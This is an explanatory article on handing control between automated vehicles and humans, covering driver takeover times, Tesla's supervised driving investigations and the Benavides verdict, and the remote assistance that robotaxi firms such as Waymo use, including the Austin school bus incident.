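A handover starts with a signal, which makes the driver's response easier to measure. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on handovers. They define takeover time as the interval from the request to the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10 per cent. They cite a meta-analysis of 520 cases in which takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds, with study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A car at 130 km/h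 travels about 98 metres in 2.72 seconds.

In another analysis, 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers took 1.14 seconds on average. These happened during tests on public roads, with a trained person paid to watch, so they are a poor guide to how quickly a customer watching a film would respond.

Response time also depends on traffic and the type of alert. In one experiment, younger drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. In another, people watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual alert and 1.95 seconds when the car added sound and vibration.

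Average response times are a poor basis for design because a minority of drivers take much longer. In one study, younger drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. If their times follow a lognormal distribution, which is common for data with a long tail of high values, one driver in 20 would need about 7 seconds and one in 100 nearly 10. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, normally makes a car wait at least 10 seconds after asking the driver to take over before it begins to stop by itself. By this estimate, about 1 driver in 125 would still not have responded by then.

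A longer warning helps only up to a point. Liang and colleagues conclude that outcomes improve when the time budget exceeds the time the driver needs, and worsen when it becomes unnecessarily long, partly because people may treat an early request as a false alarm. They suggest adapting the budget to the person:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

A car would give an earlier warning to a driver who is reading than to one who is looking at the road. This approach has been described as promising but in need of further study. It also requires the car to predict its own limits many seconds ahead, which is possible for the end of a mapped road but not for an officer who steps out from behind a van.

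### What happens after the driver takes over

A driver who responds quickly may still respond badly. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 clips of takeovers on ordinary roads by 364 drivers using driver assistance that they were supposed to supervise. They excluded takeovers for planned manoeuvres, such as turns and stops at red lights, which left 6,206 clips.

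Their main measure is time-to-collision, the time until the car would hit the one in front if neither changed speed:

time-to-collision = gap / closing speed

With a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 6 metres per second, the time-to-collision is 5 seconds. If the driver has taken over but does nothing effective for 1.2 seconds, the gap shrinks to 22.8 metres and the time-to-collision to 3.8 seconds.

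Wang and Zhou found this pattern in 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the one ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 per cent of them, the lowest time-to-collision in the next five seconds was lower than in the previous five. Where the driver braked, average time-to-collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. In 65.6 per cent of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver's first input came while the system was still on, but it takes more time to brake hard enough to stop the gap closing.

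That doesn't show that the drivers made matters worse. They took over when a gap was already closing, and the data can't show what the system would have done if they hadn't intervened. The drivers may also be unusual, because many of the recordings came from people who had installed openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and shared their data. In the study, danger often peaked after the system had disengaged, so Wang and Zhou recommend that cars keep assessing the risk while the driver's braking builds up.

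Researchers also fitted a model to how people braked after taking over, then applied it to the seconds before the takeover. The model is based on "looming", the closing speed divided by the gap, which corresponds roughly to how fast the car ahead seems to grow in the driver's view. Drivers were more likely to take over when their car was approaching more aggressively than the model would have. A system that brakes more like a person might therefore prompt fewer takeovers, including fewer unnecessary ones.

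### Overriding a correct machine

When a driver takes over from an automated system that was about to brake anyway, the takeover delays the braking. Researchers can rarely tell from road data how often this happens, because they can't see what the system would have done next. In a simulator, they can choose whether the system is right or wrong.

*The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (2020) compared systems that steer around an obstacle in an emergency. When the system steered correctly, a wheel that strongly resisted the driver led to fewer collisions, because the driver couldn't easily interfere. When the system was faulty, the same wheel led to more collisions than a softer one, because the driver couldn't easily correct the error. No single stiffness is best in both cases, so a designer has to judge whether the driver or the system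 is more likely to be wrong.

Some invented numbers show how that judgement changes as machines improve. Suppose a machine gets 100 out of 10,000 situations wrong. A supervising driver corrects 60 of those errors but also turns 0.2 per cent of the correct decisions, about 20, into failures. The pair fails 60 times, a clear improvement on the machine's 100. Now suppose a better machine makes only 10 errors. The same driver corrects 6 of them and still adds about 20, so the pair fails 24 times, more than twice as often as the machine alone. In general, if the machine is wrong in a share m of situations, the driver corrects a share c of those errors and spoils a share w of the correct decisions, the driver helps only when

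m × c > (1 − m) × w

A real driver would probably do worse than this as the machine improved, because people who rarely need to act pay less attention, which lowers c.

### Whether the pair beats the better of the two

No well-known road experiment compares the human alone, the machine alone and the two together on the same task, so there is no direct evidence that a driver and an automated car perform better together than the better of the two does alone. The HoliDes simulator test, MIT's account of Air-Guardian and Waymo's crash statistics each omit at least one of these three conditions.

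Tesla has the largest set of figures on a human and a machine driving together. It reports that cars using its supervised system had 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road, than manually driven Teslas with the standard safety features on. Comparing Teslas only with other Teslas removes one source of bias. But Tesla states that the results are observational associations and that it can't fully control for weather, time of day, traffic density or difficulty. Drivers may also switch the system off in the conditions where crashes are most likely.

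US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal criticise Tesla's public safety claims in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026). They object that Tesla counts a crash only if the system was on at some point in the five seconds before impact, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over in a dangerous situation and crashes ten seconds later, Tesla's count would leave out the crash. The longer window has the opposite bias, because it can include crashes that the driver alone caused. Even if Tesla's figures are right, they show only that a driver supervising the software does better than a driver alone. Tesla credits the driver's ability to take over as part of the result, and gives no collision rate for the software without a supervisor.

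Experiments in other fields make it unsafe to assume that a driver and an automated system do best together. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two combined. On average, the combination did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people alone outperformed the AI, and to hurt when the AI alone outperformed people. Losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions, and gains in tasks that involved creating something, such as text. Driving is closer to the decision tasks. The findings fit the invented example above, and they suggest that a human is most likely to help with what machines handle worst, such as a police traffic break, and to make things worse in ordinary traffic, where the machine may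 already be better.

### Tesla's supervised driving system

A driver who supervises an automated system is legally responsible for the machine's decisions. Tesla classes Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as level 2, so the driver, in Tesla's words, "retains full responsibility for supervising the driving environment". Because a system's level depends on what its designer intended, a manufacturer can decide who is responsible by choosing which level to design for, however much of the driving the software does.

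Critics think the name and the marketing encourage drivers to hand over more control than Tesla accepts. Markey and Blumenthal call the name misleading and cite a California judge's December 2025 ruling that Tesla had marketed Autopilot deceptively. They also argue that inflated safety figures can lead people to rely too much on the system.

Federal investigators are examining whether Tesla's driving software gives drivers a fair chance to supervise it. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare or airborne dust. The system relies on cameras and is supposed to warn the driver when they can't see well enough. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it failed to detect the problem or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's own analysis found that a later software update might have affected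 three of the nine. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation, which covers 3.2 million cars according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

A driver can see glare on the road but not how it affects the camera's picture, so supervising the system properly requires information that only the car has. NHTSA also believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting of crashes, which may hide part of the problem.

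A second investigation, described in NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers about 2.9 million Teslas and behaviour such as driving through red lights. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths in federal filings. "Engaged" means only that a system was on, so the filings don't establish what caused those crashes, and Tesla's redactions make it hard for outsiders to find out. Markey and Blumenthal complain that Tesla is the only company that regularly withholds such details as confidential.

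### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, or about 55 metres every two seconds. It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Both had been standing beside the SUV.

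In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, the first federal jury verdict over such a crash, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla owes about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The company, which had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement, asked for a new trial (Fortune, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*, 2025). Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed.

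The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked limits on where Autopilot would work, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, replies that none of these features was standard in 2019 and that no car of the time would have prevented the crash. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. The brief adds that braking for objects outside the lane would cause false alarms and rear-end crashes, and that large verdicts will discourage companies from offering new safety technology.

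The dispute is about whether a manufacturer should design for the inattention that supervision tends to produce. Loss of attention is predictable enough that it was reasonable to ask for a camera check, and a warning might have brought McGee's eyes back to the road. Tesla's strongest argument is that McGee was pressing the accelerator, because a driver who does so has taken over part of the driving, whatever he believes the car will do. The jury divided the blame in a way that reflects both arguments, assigning two-thirds to the driver.

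The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict against Tesla, or at least to cap the punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The cap would reduce the total from about $243 million to about $170 million. Electrek, a news site often critical of Tesla, argues that it would weaken one of the few ways to make the company pay for overselling its systems. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and there appears to have been no ruling by early December 2026.

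### Level 3 cars and the user-in-charge

At level 3 the system is the driver until the person takes over, so the manufacturer accepts more of the risk. Few manufacturers have done so, apart from the makers of China's first level 3 models. Honda leased a small number of level 3 cars in Japan in 2021, and Mercedes-Benz introduced Drive Pilot, a system for dense motorway traffic, in Germany in 2022. The press reported in January 2026 that Mercedes was leaving the feature out of its updated S-Class. Carmakers currently have little commercial reason to offer level 3, because they can offer a level 2 system that works on far more roads and leaves the driver responsible.

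Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the role of "user-in-charge", a person in the car who is in a position to control it while an authorised automated feature drives. The user-in-charge can't be prosecuted for how the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible instead. The person still has a driver's other duties, such as having insurance and being fit to drive. The Act also restricts marketing that could make people think a driver-assistance system drives itself, the kind of confusion that the survey on product names found. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

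The immunity ends when the person takes control, or when the time allowed for responding to a takeover request runs out. A user-in-charge who responds slowly can therefore become responsible for a car they aren't yet ready to drive. The Act deals with part of this danger by requiring that the car can cope safely if nobody responds. How well the Act works will depend on how long regulators make the response period, because it is neither reckless nor especially rare for a driver to need nearly 10 seconds to put down a book.

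## Asking a remote human for help

A driverless car has nobody in the driver's seat to take over, so its operator employs people elsewhere to answer questions the software can't settle. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) defines this remote assistance as information or advice that a human in another place gives to a vehicle driving itself. The car can usually slow down or stop while it waits for an answer, so there is much less time pressure than when a person in the car has to take over.

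Much of the public detail comes from letters that the driverless truck developer Aurora (2026) and six other companies sent to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026.

### How a request works

When Waymo's driving software meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a pool of remote agents. An agent certified for that type of question answers it and returns to the pool, rather than watching a particular car. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares this to "phone-a-friend". According to Waymo's letter, a car may send a question as an extra check even when it could proceed with confidence, and it usually resolves the question itself before the answer arrives.

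Aurora gives an unusual road closure as an example of a situation that triggers a request for help. Motional's example is a pickup area with odd traffic controls, where the car stops and sends a description of the scene and a proposed plan. The remote agent sees the scene through the car's cameras and sensors, and at Zoox also sees the car's planned next move.

Agents can give several kinds of answer:

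| Kind of answer | Example |
|---|---|
| A fact about the car | A Waymo agent checks whether the cabin is empty or clean |
| A fact about the road | A Waymo agent says whether a bus has active signals |
| Approval | A May Mobility agent approves a move outside the car's usual limits |
| A path | A Motional agent suggests two lane changes to get round a blocked lane |
| A command | A Tesla operator unlocks the doors or moves the car a short distance |

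All seven companies say the automated driving system makes the final decision, at least while it is driving. Waymo describes a car that received a suggested path, detected a cyclist about to enter it, and waited until the road was clear. This arrangement guards against a bad path much better than against a wrong answer to a factual question, because the car can compare a path with what its sensors detect. A car asks whether a bus has active signals because its software is unsure, so it may have little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

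### Remote driving and delay

In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers, brakes and accelerates. Changing Lanes reports that the Chinese operators Baidu and WeRide use it. Tesla allows it as a last resort. An operator can take over a car that is stationary or moving at no more than 2 mph, then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph with the steering fixed, but says it has never used the tool outside training.

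Delay is critical in remote driving because the operator reacts to an old picture. Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report on the inquiry, cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance. The companies gave these one-way delays, with a dash where neither the letters nor the report gives a figure:

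| Company | Where its agents work | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad | – |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | – |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | – |
| Zoox | United States | – | 333 ms |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | – | – |
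| Aurora | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | – | – |

When remote staff only give advice, these differences matter less than the time a person takes to look at the scene and respond. Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds", so an extra tenth of a second of delay from the Philippines makes little difference to a stationary car. Tesla didn't give its figure, which would be the most useful one because its staff can drive the car.

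### The Austin school bus

At about 7.55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, stopped in the right lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The weather was clear, the road was dry and it was daylight.

An empty Waymo coming the other way, in the left eastbound through-lane, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus in the eastbound lane to the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

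Waymo had finished installing the software fix from its school-bus recall eight weeks earlier, but the fix couldn't stop a car from acting on a remote human's wrong answer. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the Austin school district had counted 24 violations by Waymo cars by mid-January.

The car's software had enough evidence of a school bus to stop, but was uncertain enough to request help from the remote agent. The NTSB has not reported the probability the software assigned to the signals being active, which images the agent saw, how clearly they showed the lights and arms, or how long the agent took. The arms were on the driver's side of the bus, the side nearer the Waymo, but the cars passing between the bus and the Waymo could have briefly blocked the view. The bus had its own cameras, including some that record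 drivers who ignore the stop arms, but there is no sign that the Waymo or the agent had access to them.

The other traffic may also have misled the agent, because several cars driving past a bus without slowing would normally suggest that it isn't loading children. The behaviour of other drivers was a good guide to what the Waymo should do in the traffic break on I-280, but a bad one in Austin.

### Human error and system design

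"Human error" is a fair description of what happened, because the correct answer to the question was yes and the agent answered incorrectly. However, School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes further than the evidence, because the NTSB's account is preliminary and gives no probable cause. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

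"System design" is also fair, because Waymo chose the question and decided what the car would do with the answer. The prompt asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, so a "No" could answer either one. A safer prompt would ask only whether red lights are flashing or a stop arm is out, and would offer "can't tell" as an answer. Waymo also measures its agents on correctness and handling time. There is no evidence that the agent in Novi hurried, but a company that measures speed should check whether doing so reduces accuracy.

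The most important design choice was to let a single "No" from the remote agent send a stationary car past a bus it had already stopped for. Without the agent, the Waymo might have waited until the bus's arms folded away, in which case it would have done better alone than it did with human help.

Markey's office raises two other possible explanations, that the agent lacked a US driver's licence or that a slow connection delivered an outdated picture. Both look unlikely. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo's policy of accepting foreign licences applies to its staff in the Philippines. The arms were out while the bus was loading and still out when the Waymo passed, so a picture a fraction of a second old would have shown much the same scene.

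### Whose answer should decide?

Some invented numbers show how much the decision rule matters. Suppose a bus's signals are on. The car's software, forced to choose, wrongly clears the road 10 per cent of the time, and the agent wrongly clears it 5 per cent of the time. If the agent's answer decides, the car drives past the bus in 5 per cent of cases. If the car moves only when the software and the agent both clear the road, and their errors are independent, it does so in

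0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent of cases.

The second, stricter rule causes delays when the signals are off. Suppose the software then wrongly holds the car 20 per cent of the time and the agent does so 5 per cent of the time. The car moves off promptly only when neither makes that mistake, so it waits needlessly in 1 − 0.80 × 0.95 = 24 per cent of cases.

| Rule | Passes a bus with active signals | Waits for a bus with inactive signals |
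|---|---|---|
| Software alone decides | 10% | 20% |
| Agent alone decides | 5% | 5% |
| Both must clear the road | 0.5% | 24% |

Across 1,000 buses with active signals and 1,000 without, requiring agreement prevents 45 illegal passes and adds 190 needless waits, or about four waits for each pass prevented. The extra waits are worth accepting because a wait usually ends when the bus drives off, while an illegal pass may put a child in front of a moving car.

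However, the errors probably aren't independent. The agent looks through the car's own cameras, so glare, a dirty lens or a vehicle blocking the view affects them both. Showing the agent what the car intends to do, as Zoox does, can also draw the agent towards the car's mistake. In general,

share of cases where both are wrong = agent's error rate × chance that the software is wrong when the agent is

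If the software is wrong half the time when the agent is wrong, both are wrong in 2.5 per cent of cases, five times the rate if their errors were independent. If the software is wrong whenever the agent is, the rate is 5 per cent, and requiring agreement adds delay without preventing any of the agent's errors. The car also tends to ask about difficult scenes, where both error rates are likely to be higher than average.

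An independent source would help more than a second look at the same video. School Bus Fleet reports that the company HAAS Alert lets school buses warn approaching drivers through a transponder. A car that received this warning would have evidence that didn't depend on its cameras. Koopman suggests that Waymo could use online bus-tracking software to keep its cars away from school buses altogether.

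The NTSB hasn't published what the software had concluded before it asked for help, so it is unclear whether the stricter rule would have worked in Austin. The rule would have kept the car stopped if the software had judged "active" more likely or had reached no clear judgement. If the software had already judged "inactive" more likely and was only asking for confirmation, it would have agreed with the remote human and the rule would have let the car go.

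### When many cars ask at once

If a rule makes cars ask for help more often, there must be enough people to answer. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage. It also reports that a spike in requests created a backlog, and that the delays added to congestion.

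Queues of this kind grow quickly once demand exceeds capacity. If 70 agents each take 20 seconds per request, they can answer 210 a minute. They can keep up with 200 requests a minute, but at 300 the backlog grows by 90 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request waits more than four minutes. An article from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order, which is hard if each agent handles one car's question separately.

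In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman says regulators should now require proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake. Remote advice isn't always enough. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a Waymo blocking an ambulance during the response to a shooting in Austin. A police officer, in contact with the company, needed nearly a minute to switch off the automated driving and then drove the car into a parking garage. The ambulance took another route, and police say there were no serious consequences. Remote driving might have moved the car sooner, which is Tesla's argument for allowing it, but it would also give a distant operator control of a car at an emergency scene over a delayed video link.

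### The Senate inquiry

Markey's inquiry came from his own office, not a Senate committee. On 3 February 2026 he sent 14 questions each to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that at a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, disclosed that some of the company's agents work in the Philippines. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that a Republican congressman, Buddy Carter, shared Markey's concern.

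The office's report, published on 31 March, found that Waymo was the only one of the seven to use agents overseas or to have a substantial share of agents, about half, without a US licence. Waymo replied that those agents hold Philippine licences, learn the local American road rules and don't handle the most complex cases. A team based entirely in the US deals with collisions and the police. Waymo also says TÜV SÜD, a certification organisation, audited its programme in 2025 and confirmed that the work was assistance, not remote driving.

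All seven companies refused to say how often their cars ask for help. Waymo called the number a trade secret and "not material" to judging how well its system performs, but said requests per mile had fallen. Motional said that about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 were about unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6 per cent now. This shows that the mix of requests changed, but not that the cars ask for help less often.

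Waymo's staffing figures only loosely limit how often its cars could be getting help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, and that the fleet drives more than four million miles a week. Seventy agents work 11,760 hours a week, or one hour for about every 340 miles driven. If each agent answered a request every minute, the cars would get an answer about every six miles. At one every ten minutes, they would get one about every 57 miles, which would suggest that they are much more independent.

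Five weeks after the Austin incident, Waymo also declined to answer Markey's question about crashes and near misses in which remote assistance played a part, citing confidentiality. Motional reported none. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry, and his office said he was working on legislation to restrict the use of remote operators.

### Who gets the ticket

The remote agent isn't driving when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Texas law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator in such cases, so a citation for the Austin incident would go to Waymo and not to the agent in Michigan.

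California's police had no practical way to ticket a driverless car for a moving violation, so officers in San Bruno couldn't ticket a Waymo they stopped after an illegal U-turn in September 2025. Officers can now send the manufacturer a notice, but it isn't a fine. Its effect depends on whether the state's motor vehicle regulator acts on the record, as it did when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways.

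Some newer rules cover how companies operate as well as how their cars drive. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas now requires robotaxi operators to have a licence and an emergency response plan, after robotaxis blocked first responders. Rogers's *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (2026) reports that a Washington, DC, bill revised in November 2026 would let the city limit remote operators' hours, set how many cars each may cover and require them to hold a driver's licence. A limit on cars per remote operator would be a crude tool, because the number of operators a fleet needs depends on how often its cars request help.

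### What remote help solves and what it can hide

The case for remote help is that it uses people where they are most likely to be useful. A driver supervising an automated car has to stay alert through long uneventful hours, while a remote agent answers a specific question and the car can usually wait. Remote help is also cheap enough to cover a large fleet, and Motional says it can use the answers as training data so that its cars need to ask less often. When a car is unsure, for example because its gesture recogniser abstains, asking is better than guessing.

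The case against remote help is that the public sees a car complete its trip without knowing whether the software or a person solved the hardest part. Waymo's crash rate measures its cars and agents together. That is the right measure for someone deciding whether to allow the service, but it doesn't show what the software can do alone, or what would happen if the agents were overloaded. The fleet may also grow too large for its agents to support. Claims Journal refers to reports that Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 cars, which would need about 470 agents on duty at the present ratio of agents to cars.

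Remote help is also limited because agents hear only about problems the software detects, and adding staff can't change that. When Waymo's cars failed to recognise closed lanes in Phoenix, the software registered no uncertainty, so it didn't ask for help.

Waymo has a point that the raw number of requests would mislead people, since many are routine checks that the car resolves itself. The share of requests in which the answer changed what the car did would be more informative, as would the agents' error rate. Markey asked for that share but didn't get it. Waymo says it logs every interaction and measures its agents' correctness, so it should be able to calculate both figures.
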